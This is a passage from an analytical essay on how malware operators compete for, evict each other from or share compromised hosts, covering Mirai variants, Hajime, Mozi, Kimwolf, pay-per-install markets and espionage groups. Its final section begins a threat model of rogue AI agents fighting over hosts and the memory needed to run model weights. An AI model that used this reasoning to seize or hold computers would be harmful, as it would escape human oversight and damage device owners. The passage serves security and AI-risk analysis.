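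It is hard to tell how much Welchia reduced Blaster's spread. InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* quotes a Symantec employee who saw infections fall by about 15 to 20% in 48 hours, but owners were also patching their computers at the time. A successor, Nachi-B, followed in 2004. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* describes how it patched some versions of Windows and deleted files left by the Mydoom worm, which Netsky was also removing at the time. Nachi-B got in through four flaws and patched one of them.

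Wifatch did something similar on home routers and other small devices. A researcher noticed it on his router in 2014, and Symantec (2015) estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices. Wifatch shut down Telnet, tried to remove other malware and left a notice for the owner to change the password and update the firmware. According to the notice, which the SANS Internet Storm Center reproduced, owners could remove Wifatch by rebooting.

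On one make of video recorder, Wifatch could schedule a weekly reboot. Symantec suggests that Wifatch's author had no good way to defend these recorders and used reboots to clear out malware instead. This crude form of eviction needs no list of rivals, but it leaves the device open to the next infection.

Hajime's purpose is less clear. About every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a well-intentioned hacker, "just a white hat, securing some systems". Hajime had no code for DDoS attacks, and as of 2019 Herwig and colleagues knew of no attack it had launched. But its author could run commands on any infected device and add new functions at any time. Hajime also kept gaining new ways to break in, and after one such update in 2018 it had about 95,000 active devices. Much of this would be useful either for protecting as many devices as possible or for building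 a botnet to use later.

### Whether the owner is better off

Wifatch's author argued that owners did benefit. In a reply to Symantec, the author admitted to feeling bad about using other people's devices, but thought that removing other malware should more than make up for this by saving bandwidth and electricity and preventing theft of money. The author also pointed out that Wifatch infected only devices with well-known passwords, which anyone could have broken into. Without Wifatch or Hajime, such a device would often be infected by Mirai and used to attack other people.

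The strongest reason for doubt is that the owner has to trust a stranger who can still control the device. Wifatch accepted only commands that carried its author's cryptographic signature, but the author conceded that someone could steal the key or that a bug could let anybody in. Asked whether owners should trust Wifatch, the author replied, "Of course not, you should secure your device." A well-meaning author can also do damage by accident, as Welchia's faulty patches show. Hajime blocks port 7547, which many internet providers use to manage their customers' routers remotely, so it might make those routers harder for providers to fix.

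These worms also give little lasting protection to devices that lose all changes when they reboot. Symantec describes a cycle in which a device is infected by Mirai one day, Hajime the next, and another worm after that. BrickerBot, also released in the name of security, broke the cycle by deleting or corrupting system files until the device stopped working.

The owner of a camera with a default password is probably a little better off with Hajime than with Mirai, at least until the next reboot. On a company server, by contrast, an intruder like the one behind DripDropper may keep out noisier criminals by quietly fixing the vulnerability, but those criminals' miners or data-theft tools would at least give administrators something to notice. After the fix, the next vulnerability scan comes back clean, and the administrators have one less reason to look for the intruder who is still there.

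## When vulnerable devices are scarce enough to fight over

Evicting rivals and locking them out is worthwhile only if another intruder can get into the same host. The contested pool consists of the hosts that two or more intruders can infect, and it can be much smaller than the total number of vulnerable hosts.

Suppose a million devices are vulnerable and each of two botnets can infect 300,000 of them. The botnets may have no targets in common if they exploit flaws in different products, but if both try the same default passwords, they compete for the same 300,000 devices. In that case, the other 700,000 don't ease the competition, because neither botnet can infect them.

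Competition also depends on what share of the vulnerable devices is already infected. Two botnets that each hold 1% of the same pool will rarely meet, because nearly every new infection will land on an uninfected device. Competition becomes serious when most of the devices an operator can reach are already infected.

### Mirai variants in early 2018

Griffioen and Doerr, in *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things* (2020), measured such a pool of devices between January and March 2018, when Mirai's source code had been public for more than a year. For six weeks they ran 7,500 honeypots that imitated devices with an open Telnet port. They also recorded traffic to about 65,000 unused internet addresses, which receive little besides scans.

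The honeypots could identify variants from the test command Mirai sends when it checks a password. The command contains the malware's name, and a device that has accepted the login returns an error message with that name in it. People who built variants usually chose their own name, such as MIORI, JOSHO or MASUTA. Griffioen and Doerr counted 39 variants on 203,920 hosts. MIORI was the largest, with 75,249 hosts, and the variant still calling itself MIRAI had 62,235. Only ten variants had more than 2,000 hosts.

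A second quirk of Mirai let Griffioen and Doerr date each infection. Mirai picks the addresses it scans with a home-made random number generator, whose starting values come from the clock and a few other numbers that are easy to guess. A computer can try all the plausible starting values in a fraction of a second and find the ones that reproduce the scans. Those values include the time the malware started, so the researchers could see when a device had rebooted and been infected again.

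On an average day about 27,200 devices became infected and about 26,800 became clean. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that malware had exploited before. Most devices were reinfected by the variant they had just lost rather than by a rival. About 175,000 had only one variant throughout the study, and about 28,000, roughly one in seven, switched from one variant to another at least once.

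These figures are compatible because 88.5% is a share of infections, while the other two count devices. If the daily rate held for the six weeks of the honeypot study, there were more than 1.1 million infections, or between five and six per device. A camera that rebooted five times and caught the same variant each time would count as five of the infections in the 88.5%, but not as a takeover.

After a reboot, the malware that last infected a device has a large advantage over its rivals. When the same variant returned, it took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for all reinfections. If the 33-hour average includes these quick returns, rivals took even longer. The previous operator already has a working login and doesn't need to scan for the device again. Griffioen and Doerr suspect that some operators also watch for devices that stop making contact and reinfect them at once, as CounterCraft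 concluded about Kinsing. They could not confirm this from outside the botnets.

Rivals mostly got in after a reboot, because a running copy of Mirai normally blocks the Telnet port. The main exception was the gap on port 2323. Griffioen and Doerr found two or more variants at once on 8.9% of infected devices. Two devices behind one internet address can look like a single shared device, so the researchers looked for programs that stopped scanning at the same moment, as would happen if one device rebooted.

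Larger botnets also found free devices sooner because they had more bots scanning, which put small botnets competing for the same devices at a disadvantage. The correlation between a botnet's size and the time it took to pick up a device from a rival was about −0.5. Griffioen and Doerr say that size explains half of the difference between variants, but the usual measure, the square of the correlation, gives a quarter.

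Some small botnets got around the handicap by finding devices that nobody else could enter. MASUTA's password list had only one login that no other variant tried, the default for an old video recorder. After adding it, MASUTA grew from 810 to 3,455 hosts in Vietnam in a single day. Another variant, AKUMA, had 17 unique logins, including one for a mobile router popular in Japan, and most of its hosts were in Japan.

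An operator may not keep such a niche to itself for long. Griffioen and Doerr observed new passwords spreading from one variant to another, mostly from large botnets to smaller ones. Once a second operator has copied a password, both compete for the devices that use it.

### Why Mirai depended on its operators

A worm's reproduction number is the average number of new infections that each infected host causes before it becomes clean. The worm spreads if this number is above 1 and dwindles if it is below 1. Griffioen and Doerr calculated 1.0033 for Mirai and its variants together, which seems just enough for survival. Yet they conclude that Mirai would die out if operators stopped using their loaders, the servers that install the malware, to keep infecting vulnerable devices.

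The measured number includes infections that operators started themselves, from lists of devices they already knew. For every 1,000 infections that ended, about 1,003 new ones began. If just four of those came from the lists, the bots' own scanning produced only 999, and the total would fall without the operators' help. The lists probably accounted for far more than four in a thousand, because the variants often gained many devices in a sudden burst, whereas thousands of bots scanning at random should add devices slowly and steadily.

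But the number alone doesn't prove that Mirai would disappear. Any worm that has filled its pool of vulnerable hosts has a measured reproduction number close to 1, because most of the hosts its bots find are already taken. If the loaders stopped, more hosts would become free and each bot would find more victims, so Mirai might settle at a smaller size. It spread fast on its first day in 2016, when few vulnerable hosts were taken, though loaders helped it then too.

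### Hajime and Mozi

Four years later, two other botnets of routers and cameras hardly overlapped. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi from July 2022 to February 2023. Both are peer-to-peer, meaning infected devices pass instructions to each other instead of relying on a central server. The researchers' software could therefore pose as a member, ask each device for the addresses of others and keep checking which were still active.

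On an average day, Hajime had about 14,300 devices and Mozi had about 17,100. On every day of the study, less than 1% of their addresses appeared in both botnets within 24 hours. Over the eight months, 16,221 addresses did so at least once.

Even among those addresses, most did not involve a takeover. Many homes and companies put several devices behind one internet address, and providers move addresses from one customer to another. If an address showed Hajime, then Mozi, then Hajime again, Böck and colleagues assumed that two infected devices were sharing it. They counted a possible takeover only if the botnets never overlapped and the second appeared within six hours of the first. That left 611 cases, and in some of them the address had probably moved to another customer.

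The rule could also miss real takeovers. If Mozi took a recorder from Hajime after one reboot and Hajime regained it after the next, the sequence would look the same as two devices sharing an address. But this could not change the result much, because even if all 16,221 addresses were takeovers, they would make up less than 1% of the roughly 1.8 million addresses seen during the study.

Half of Hajime's infections ended within about five and a half hours and half of Mozi's within about seven, apparently mostly because devices rebooted. Mozi could restart itself after a reboot on most devices, but Hajime could not. Mozi therefore had many chances to infect devices that Hajime had lost, but it almost never did.

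The most likely reason is that the two botnets mostly infected different products. Hajime had 10 ways of breaking in and Mozi had 15, but they shared only four, one of which was guessing Telnet passwords. Böck and colleagues looked up a sample of the infected addresses in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan had entries for about 11,400 Hajime addresses, and 4,631 of those entries mentioned MikroTik, whose routers had a flaw that Hajime exploited and Mozi did not. The botnets also differed in location, with 93% of Mozi's infections in China, Russia, India and Greece, and Hajime's spread over far more countries.

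Böck and colleagues suggest that operators may deliberately exploit different flaws to have devices to themselves. This is plausible but hard to test with these two botnets, because their overlap in 2022 reflected old choices. Nobody had updated Hajime since 2018, and Chinese police had arrested Mozi's operators in 2021.

Some devices should have been open to both botnets through the four ways in that they shared. Other malware may have held those devices by 2022, or their owners may have fixed them. One of the two botnets may also have won them long before, in which case there would be as few takeovers to observe as if the two had never competed.

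### A model with two strains

A simple model shows why sharing a pool of vulnerable hosts matters so much. Suppose two strains of malware, A and B, spread by random scanning, and neither can enter a host that is already infected. Infected hosts reboot at the same rate whichever strain they hold, and after a reboot either strain can infect them again.

In an empty pool, A has a reproduction number of 2 and B has 1.5. As the pool fills up, more of their scans reach hosts that are already infected. If a share *f* of the pool is free, the effective reproduction numbers are 2*f* for A and 1.5*f* for B. A strain grows while its effective number is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1.

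If A is alone, it grows until only half the pool is free, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. If B then arrives, its effective number is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each generation of B's infections is a quarter smaller than the last, so B dies out.

B dies out even if it arrives first. On its own, B levels off at a third of the pool, leaving two thirds free. When A arrives, its effective reproduction number is 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, so it spreads until only half the pool is free, which is too little to sustain B.

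Neither strain removes the other in this version. A wins by leaving too few free hosts for B. Operators who never evict a competitor can therefore still drive it out if both need the same hosts.

The slower strain, B, can win instead if it can enter hosts that A occupies and remove A, while A cannot do the same to B. B can then spread to every host it doesn't already hold, so it grows to a third of the pool, as if A were absent. That leaves at most two thirds of the pool free for A, which now loses hosts to B as well as to reboots. A loses one host to B for every two it loses to reboots, and its effective number falls to about 0.89. Because this is below 1, A dies out.

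| Situation | A's final share | B's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Same pool, no eviction | 1/2 | None |
| Same pool, only A evicts | 1/2 | None |
| Same pool, only B evicts | None | 1/3 |
| Separate pools | 1/2 of its own pool | 1/3 of its own pool |

This gives the operator of a slow botnet good reason to add a killer module, and the operator of a fast one good reason to secure its infected devices against rivals. If A closes every entry point that B could use, B can no longer evict it, and the outcome is again the one in the first row.

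When the pools are separate, neither strain affects the other and both survive. Suppose instead that they partly overlap, and B can infect 900 hosts, of which A can infect 600. A occupies half of those 600, which leaves 600 of B's 900 hosts free and makes B's effective number 1.5 × 2/3, or exactly 1. With these reproduction numbers, B survives if more than a third of its hosts are out of A's reach. MASUTA's single extra password could give it enough such hosts to survive alongside a rival.

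Hajime and Mozi resemble the case of separate pools. The Mirai variants of 2018 largely shared one pool, yet 39 of them coexisted where the model predicts one winner. The weaker variants could have survived because all of them had nearly the same code. Their reproduction numbers were therefore probably close, and a slightly weaker strain takes a long time to disappear. Some variants also had niches of their own, which could have helped them survive.

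Loaders can also keep a losing strain alive for as long as its operator keeps adding hosts. B has an effective number of 0.75. If its operator adds 1,000 hosts from a list in the time that a typical infection lasts, those hosts infect 750 more, which infect about 560, and so on. B then settles at 4,000 hosts instead of dying out.

The model leaves out the previous occupant's advantage after a reboot and treats every host as equally easy to find. In *Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation*, Lee, Clark and colleagues (2016) give a more general version, in which hosts form a network and defenders patch them. Any two strains either compete, with the newcomer removing the other, or coexist on the same host. Lee and colleagues warn that models underestimate how far several strains spread when they take the common shortcut of treating each host's infections as independent of its neighbours'.

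### Rapper Bot's devices change hands

When police take down a botnet, they suddenly free up vulnerable devices for rival malware. In the model, removing A would double B's effective reproduction number from 0.75 to 1.5, so B would start to spread instead of dying out.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running Rapper Bot, a DDoS botnet. Rapper Bot had competed with Aisuru for the same routers, cameras and video recorders (Krebs on Security, 2025). After the authorities seized its control servers, the infected devices had no operator, and most were as vulnerable as before.

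McMillan (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* that the takedown freed as many as 95,000 devices. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, described a free-for-all in which Aisuru's operators took more than a quarter of them and immediately used them in record-breaking attacks. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout said other botnets took the rest. He told Krebs on Security that even after an owner reboots and cleans a device, other malware will generally infect it within minutes of it going back online.

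The number of freed devices is uncertain. The US government estimated that Rapper Bot had about 65,000 devices just before the arrest, according to Krebs on Security. A quarter of that is about 16,000, compared with 24,000 on the higher estimate. Aisuru had around 300,000 hosts that autumn, so the captured devices probably made up 5% to 8% of it.

Aisuru's operators gained far more by finding a new way to infect devices. In April 2025 they reportedly broke into the server that distributes updates for Totolink, a maker of cheap routers. According to *The $30 Trojan horse* (Meyer, 2026), a presentation by a researcher on Nokia's Deepfield team, this one operation gave them more than 100,000 routers. A rival without access to that server could not have competed for those routers in the same way.

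Operators know they benefit from each other's arrests. In messages quoted in the criminal complaint, Rapper Bot's alleged operator and a partner mocked their competitors at Aisuru for attracting attention for no money by attacking Krebs on Security, the website of journalist Brian Krebs. "Childish, but good. Let them die," the partner wrote. Rapper Bot was shut down first, and someone celebrating with Aisuru's operators on Telegram later used the arrested man's name as a joke.

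### Kimwolf and its successors

The March 2026 takedown led to a larger contest. Kimwolf, the biggest of the four botnets involved, had spread in an unusual way, through residential proxy networks. A paying customer of such a network could send a request back to the device relaying it. On many cheap television boxes, this gave access to a debugging service that required no password.

The trick reached devices that ordinary scanning cannot find because they are behind home routers. Meyer estimates that 100 to 200 million devices were potentially exploitable this way, compared with about a million active bots at the peak of the older camera and router botnets. Kimwolf used around three million in attacks.

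The security company Synthient published the flaw on 2 January 2026, which helped slow Kimwolf but also alerted other operators to it. On 19 March, the day of the takedown, Krebs on Security reported that several botnets had since copied the method and were competing for the same devices. According to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*, Nokia had reported a day earlier that a new Mirai descendant on Android television boxes aggressively removed competing malware.

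In June, Craig Labovitz, Deepfield's chief technology officer, reported in Nokia's *One year later* (2026) that Kimwolf was no longer active but had "fragmented into more than 20 competing botnets". The median attack used between 20,000 and 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. Labovitz attributes the drop to fierce competition for the same pool of devices. Together, the successors launched at least as many attacks a day as before.

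"Fragmented" better describes what happened to Kimwolf's supply of devices than what happened to its operators. Meyer speaks of a "land rush" in which independent operators adopted the method once it had proved effective, and at least one of the new botnets, Drifter, had a separately written code base. Aisuru and Kimwolf, by contrast, appear to have belonged to one operation, so they were not rivals.

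### How far to trust Nokia's counts

Labovitz also writes that the number of devices active in DDoS botnets each day rose over the year from roughly 1 million to between 8 and 9 million, figures he calls "point-in-time estimates". The same article recommends a Nokia product for blocking these botnets, so Nokia has a commercial interest in a large number. Nokia also has unusually good data. *Blurring the lines* (Meyer, 2025) lists samples of traffic from cooperating internet providers, scans of the internet and searches for active proxies.

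Part of the increase may come from a change in what Nokia counts. An earlier chart in Meyer's 2026 presentation shows growth from 1 million to 5 million, but the first figure covers what Nokia calls enterprise botnets, made up of routers and webcams, and the second adds residential proxies. Many of those proxies existed before anyone used them for DDoS attacks, so adding them to the total doesn't imply new infections.

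Counts of a single botnet have varied widely too. In March 2025, some reports put a botnet called Eleven11bot at 86,400 devices. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, found that this estimate had mistaken the normal traffic of a common type of video recorder for a sign of infection, and thought the true number was probably below 5,000. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Nokia still counted more than 30,000 devices taking part in attacks. In a June 2026 article, Labovitz put the same botnet, which he says some people call Rapper Bot, at roughly 100,000 devices. Meyer put Rapper Bot at 30,000 to 50,000 in early 2025. The botnet may have changed in size, but a threefold difference within one team is a reason to treat these counts with caution.

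Counting internet addresses instead of devices adds another error, which is larger over longer periods. Böck and colleagues recorded about 880,000 addresses for Hajime over eight months, about 60 times the number of devices active on an average day. But within a single day, addresses outnumbered their estimate of devices by only about 25%. A daily count such as Nokia's should therefore be much less inflated than a yearly total. Several infected devices can also share one address, which lowers the count.

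Lumen's *Symbiotic Parasites* reports nearly 20 million addresses a day across more than 30 botnets that sell proxy connections. This makes Nokia's figure of 8 or 9 million devices plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Lumen counts proxies whether or not they take part in DDoS attacks.

Nokia's claim about competition is better supported than its totals, because Krebs on Security also reported several botnets pursuing the same devices. It is less clear how scarce those devices are. If 100 million really were open to the attack and botnets used only 9 million, more than 90% would be free and rivals would seldom meet on the same device. Either far fewer devices were open by then, perhaps because some proxy companies had fixed the flaw, or the botnets became smaller for some other reason. Some may not have had long to grow, since so many operators started at about the same time.

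### When the old operator keeps the way in

A takedown does not always leave hosts open to rivals. IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, lost much of its infrastructure to a coordinated operation in January 2026. CyberScoop reports that it recovered to nearly half its strength within hours and later grew larger than before. Nokia found that disrupted proxy networks moved to other servers and regained their size within weeks. Kimwolf's devices went to competitors, but these networks seem to have recovered mainly because their operators could reconnect to devices that still ran their software.

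The botnet that Google disrupted in November 2026 differed because Videostrong controlled access through a backdoor in its own television boxes, so its criminal customers did not need to race each other to find them. According to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, the operation covered 1.3 million boxes and probably cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised devices. With Videostrong's servers gone, a newcomer would have to find another flaw, such as an open debugging service. Programs that earlier customers installed may still be running, and any that connect to servers other than Videostrong's would give those customers a head start.

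## When several intruders share a host

More than a dozen malware families reached Videostrong's television boxes through the same backdoor, so several criminals could use one box at once. There are four quite different explanations for finding two intruders on a host with no sign of a fight, so it doesn't necessarily mean they have a truce.

Two intruders may share a host because one doesn't know the other is there. A botnet's malware often sits hidden and idle until its operator needs it, and Baammi (2018) notes in *Malware static analysis and DDoS capabilities detection* that programs from different hackers can live on one device in this way. An intruder may also know about the other and leave it alone because removing it isn't worth the trouble. One may be paying the other for access. Or both programs may belong to the same operator, who has no reason to make them compete.

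These explanations lead to different predictions. A bot that has merely overlooked its neighbour will remove it as soon as someone adds the neighbour's name to its kill list. A paying customer's program is probably safe as long as the payments continue.

### Using another group's access

One intruder can also take advantage of another's break-in. Turla, a Russian espionage group that Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, often moves into computers that someone else has already broken into. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years.

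From late 2022, Turla got into the servers that controlled the malware of Storm-0156, an espionage group based in Pakistan, though Microsoft doesn't know how. Turla could then use Storm-0156's backdoors, programs that give an intruder lasting remote access, to download its own. Computers in Afghanistan's foreign ministry and intelligence service ended up with malware from both groups. Turla depended on Storm-0156, which presumably didn't know it was helping.

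Turla gave some of its files nearly the same names as Storm-0156's, and Microsoft suggests that Turla may have wanted to be mistaken for that group. If so, Turla had another reason to leave Storm-0156's malware in place, because investigators who found it could blame Storm-0156 for the intrusion.

In India, Turla mostly stayed off the victims' computers. It installed its tools on the servers where Storm-0156 kept documents stolen from Indian military and defence organisations, which let it copy the documents from there. Microsoft saw Turla use a Storm-0156 backdoor to reach a victim's computer in India only once.

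In March and April 2024, Turla reached Ukrainian military devices through Amadey, malware that criminals mostly use to install cryptocurrency miners. Microsoft could not tell whether Turla had paid for this access or hijacked it.

### Pay-per-install

If Turla did pay, it used a kind of service that criminals have offered for many years. In a pay-per-install market, an operator pays someone else to put malware on hosts. Caballero, Grier and colleagues, in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), studied four of these services by writing programs that imitated the services' own software. They collected more than a million files in six months. The operators of 12 of the world's 20 most common malware families at the time bought infections this way.

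The buyer, called a client, pays the service and supplies the malware. The service usually leaves the break-ins to affiliates, who infect computers by whatever method they like and install a small program called a downloader. The downloader fetches and runs the clients' malware, then sends the affiliate's identification number to the service, which pays the affiliate. Clients paid $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the United States and Britain, and less than $10 per thousand in the cheapest countries.

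Some affiliates may run botnets themselves. They can keep their own malware on a host and also install downloaders from several services, which earns them more money but means giving up exclusive control of the host.

The services put several clients' programs on the same computer, and Caballero and colleagues never saw one try to give a single client sole use of a computer. Prices help explain why, since a service pays the affiliate once per computer but can charge every client. If four clients each pay $100 for the same thousand computers, the service collects $400. A client who wanted sole use would have to offer more than that, and could not easily check that it had got it. The service couldn't honestly promise sole use either, because it generally doesn't know what else is running on the computers.

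A host could acquire several kinds of malware within minutes. When Caballero and colleagues ran one downloader from a service called LoaderAdv in a controlled network, it started a chain of installations that took less than ten minutes and brought in the spam bots Rustock and Pushdo, the password stealer Zeus, and the downloader of a competing service, GoldInstall.

In August 2010, the pay-per-install services LoaderAdv and GoldInstall both distributed Zeus and SpyEye, although SpyEye had an option to delete Zeus. A client who paid to have Zeus installed on a computer could therefore lose that computer to another client of the same service.

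The market has some protection against cheating. Affiliates earn nothing until their downloader has run the clients' programs and reported back, and clients pay only once for each computer. Some affiliates still bought installs from a rival service, or from the one they were selling to, apparently to profit from price differences. Caballero and colleagues suspect that a service could detect when its own installs were being sold back to it and refuse to pay twice.

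These checks all test whether a program ran, which is fairly easy to confirm. It is much harder to check how crowded a computer is, and affiliates have a reason to overcrowd it. Each extra program earns them another payment but makes the owner more likely to notice something and clean the computer. If that happens, the clients who have already paid bear the loss.

Similar markets exist for software that is unwanted but not plainly criminal, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages. Developers of this software paid $0.10 to $1.50 per install, according to *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016).

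### Loader chains

A loader is malware whose main job is to install other malware. The server that installs Mirai is also called a loader. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes the supply of loaders as volatile, with new families still appearing.

The best-known chain of this kind began with Emotet, which spread by email. Emotet's operators let a separate group install TrickBot on infected computers, where it stole passwords and explored the victim's network. If the victim was a company that could afford a large ransom, the attackers then used Ryuk to encrypt its files and demanded money to restore them. Emotet's operators earned their share by providing access, and the attackers at the end of the chain made much of their money from ransoms.

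The last step in this chain was probably a handover within one organisation rather than a trade between strangers, because the security company CrowdStrike regarded Ryuk's operators as part of the group behind TrickBot. That would have made it easier to agree on timing. Ryuk alerts the owner and leaves the computer almost useless to anyone else, so it has to run after the passwords are stolen. An independent ransomware group might have attacked too early.

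The trade between Emotet and TrickBot also outlasted a police operation. The authorities took Emotet down in January 2021, and that November TrickBot began installing it again on computers TrickBot had infected. A group that expects to need a former supplier again has reason to help it recover.

### Gamaredon and Turla

Groups that work for the same state can share access without payment. Gamaredon and Turla are both linked to the FSB, Russia's main security service, but to different centres within it. Gamaredon infects hundreds or thousands of Ukrainian computers. ESET's *Russian FSB-linked Gamaredon and Turla team up to target high-profile Ukrainian entities* (2025) reports that Turla appeared on only seven, which it probably chose for the secrets they held.

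Gamaredon had broken into four of those seven in January 2025, and Turla's backdoor, Kazuar, followed in February. On one of the four, a Gamaredon tool restarted Kazuar, possibly after it had crashed. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools also installed Kazuar on Ukrainian computers. Two groups interested in the same government could easily end up on the same computers by chance, but chance can't explain why one group's tools would restart and install the other's backdoor.

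Paganini (2025), in *ESET uncovers Gamaredon–Turla collaboration in Ukraine cyberattacks*, quotes the three explanations ESET considered. ESET thinks Gamaredon very likely gave Turla's operators access. It thinks Gamaredon is unlikely to have been using Kazuar itself, because such a noisy group probably would not have limited a new tool to a few computers.

The remaining possibility is that Turla hijacked Gamaredon's malware, as it did with Storm-0156. ESET also considers this unlikely, because Turla would have had to reproduce Gamaredon's whole chain of tools. But ESET cannot rule it out, because one of those tools contains a token that lets anyone who finds it change the pages where the tool gets its commands.

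Turla's record makes hijacking more plausible than ESET's "unlikely" suggests. In January 2024, Turla probably also used another Russia-based group's backdoor to reach a Ukrainian military device, and Microsoft did not know how Turla had gained control of the backdoor. But Faou, an ESET researcher, points out that ESET reported in 2020 that Gamaredon was providing access to a group called InvisiMole. Cooperation still seems the best explanation, although Trend Micro, which has looked at similar cases, says it cannot confirm cooperation.

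Even then, the case is somewhere between trading and sharing an operator. Paganini notes that Russian agencies compete fiercely with each other, but groups within one agency often cooperate.

### Earth Estries and Earth Naga

Trend Micro's *The Rise of Collaborative Tactics Among China-aligned Cyber Espionage Campaigns* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between two China-aligned groups. In January 2025, Earth Estries probably broke into a web server at a government agency in Southeast Asia and installed its own backdoor, CrowDoor. In March it tried several ways of installing a different backdoor, ShadowPad, on other computers there. One copy arrived through CrowDoor and connected to a server that Trend Micro links to Earth Naga. Trend Micro had seen Earth Estries install Earth Naga's malware once before, at a mobile phone retailer in November 2024.

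Trend Micro infers that two groups are cooperating when three conditions hold: there is no trace of one group hijacking the other, the second group's malware arrives in the same process or network session as the first group's, and the new malware or its control server does not belong to the first group. If two groups merely came in through the same vulnerable public server, Trend Micro assumes they probably did so independently.

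These rules are sensible, but a careful hijacker might leave no trace. The rules also depend on knowing which group is using each piece of malware. Several China-aligned groups use ShadowPad, so the link to Earth Naga depends largely on the control server. If Trend Micro has attributed that server to the wrong group, Earth Estries may have been using two backdoors itself.

Some evidence suggests that the groups are separate. Their methods have long differed, and in 2025 they broke into the same two telecommunications companies separately. A single team would have had little reason to break in twice.

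Trend Micro calls the arrangement "Premier Pass-as-a-Service". The published cases show that access changed hands, but not that anyone runs a business providing it. Trend Micro presents the service as a hypothesis and expects it to have few users, if it exists, because sharing access carries a large risk of exposure.

### Five botnets or one operation

Nokia investigated five botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid, MossadProxy and Cecilio, but it is uncertain whether they had separate operators. They used different methods to infect devices and five different channels to receive orders. The March 2026 takedown targeted all of them except Cecilio.

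Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) explains that researchers noticed a custom change to the encryption one botnet used to hide its communications, then found the same change in a botnet that had seemed unrelated. They later found shared password lists and overlapping servers, and two of the botnets contained the same 15 port numbers in the same order. Slides by Nokia Deepfield (2026) add that some of the botnets had identical signing certificates, which identify whoever released a program.

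Nokia's article, written by a marketing director, concludes that the intruders were "a single operation disguised as several independent ones". But it also describes five operations working together, which is a different claim. It adds that Cecilio has different underlying code and seems more loosely connected to the rest.

The shared passwords are weak evidence, because the Mirai variants of 2018 copied each other's passwords too. The shared list of ports looks much stronger, because two programmers who each chose 15 ports at random would have about a 1 in 10<sup>72</sup> chance of picking the same ones in the same order. This rules out coincidence, but one operator could still have copied the list from the other, just as many people copied Mirai.

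The certificates are harder to explain by copying, because signing a program requires a private key that is not in the program. They point to a common developer, or at least to people who trusted each other with the key. However, a developer who built botnets for several paying customers could leave the same traces, so the evidence for a common developer is stronger than the evidence for a common owner.

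Kimwolf and MossadProxy both got into Android television boxes through the same exposed maintenance port, so they should often have ended up on the same boxes. If they removed each other, that would be evidence against a single owner, but leaving each other alone wouldn't show that they had one, because two owners could have cooperated.

In July 2026, Nokia Deepfield traced three programs to one operator: Jackskid, a second program that turns home connections into proxies, and a Mirai bot that does some of the same work. Newer versions of Jackskid have the proxy program built in. An operator who owns both programs can merge them and use each host for attacks and proxy traffic without removing either one.

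### When sharing pays

Whether two intruders can share a host depends mainly on what they use it for. The operators of two cryptocurrency miners have good reason to fight over the processor, but either would gain almost nothing by removing a password stealer, which barely uses it. Two password stealers can also share a host, at least until one operator's activity gets a stolen account closed.

Sharing is more attractive when each side can do something the other can't. A miner's operator has little to offer another miner, but may control hosts that a thief or a spy would pay to enter, as Turla may have done with Amadey. A thief who has collected a company's passwords but doesn't know how to extort money from it can gain by passing them to a ransomware group. In *Gamaredon x Turla*, Faou and Rusnák describe a similar division of labour, in which one group gets and keeps access and the other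 exploits it with more advanced tools.

Repeated dealings help keep sellers honest when it is hard to check what they have done. A thief can sell the same password to five buyers, and none of them may find out until the account is locked. A miner's operator could install a customer's program, collect the fee and delete the program a week later. The prospect of losing future orders discourages both kinds of cheating. It doesn't deter operators whose programs meet by accident, because they may not know whom to contact, let alone expect further business.

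The risk of alerting the owner can favour either sharing or eviction. Removing a rival can itself attract attention, for instance if a miner's kill list shuts down the owner's database. That is a good reason for a miner to leave alone malware that quietly steals data, but probably not enough to make it share the processor with another miner.

A miner can expose a thief on the same server by slowing the server down. Suppose the owner would take 100 days on average to discover a thief working alone, but only 20 if a miner were there too. A thief who stays to collect new passwords would lose 80 days of access and should want the miner gone, while one who copies everything in the first hour and leaves would lose almost nothing.

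Long-term intruders seem to worry that other malware on a host will expose them. FireEye suspected that the intruder behind NOTROBIN removed miners to avoid drawing administrators' attention. On some Ukrainian devices it had reached through Amadey, Turla looked in the folder where Microsoft's antivirus program keeps its logs. Microsoft thinks Turla wanted to know whether the program had already flagged Amadey.

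PCPJack doesn't fit this pattern, because it stays on its hosts but leaves most miners running. This makes it a little more plausible that its operators are motivated by a grudge against TeamPCP.

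## What a host must offer an AI agent

Rogue AI agents would share malware operators' reason to fight over hosts only if suitable hosts were scarce for agents too. Whether they are scarce depends on what an agent needs from a host.

The program that carries out the model's commands, often called the harness, is small and can run on almost any computer. An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere needs only room for the harness and an internet connection, while one that carries its own weights also needs a host powerful enough to run the model.

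### How much memory a model needs

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chip that runs it, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 35 GB, and one with a trillion takes 500 GB. At 16 bits, a common precision for published models, they take 140 GB and 2,000 GB. Using fewer bits saves memory but usually makes the model a little less accurate.

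The model also needs working memory, which grows with the amount of text it is handling. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses about a third of a megabyte for each token (a word or part of a word) if it stores this data at 16 bits. An agent that has read 100,000 tokens of commands and results would need about 33 GB of working memory, almost as much as the 4-bit weights.

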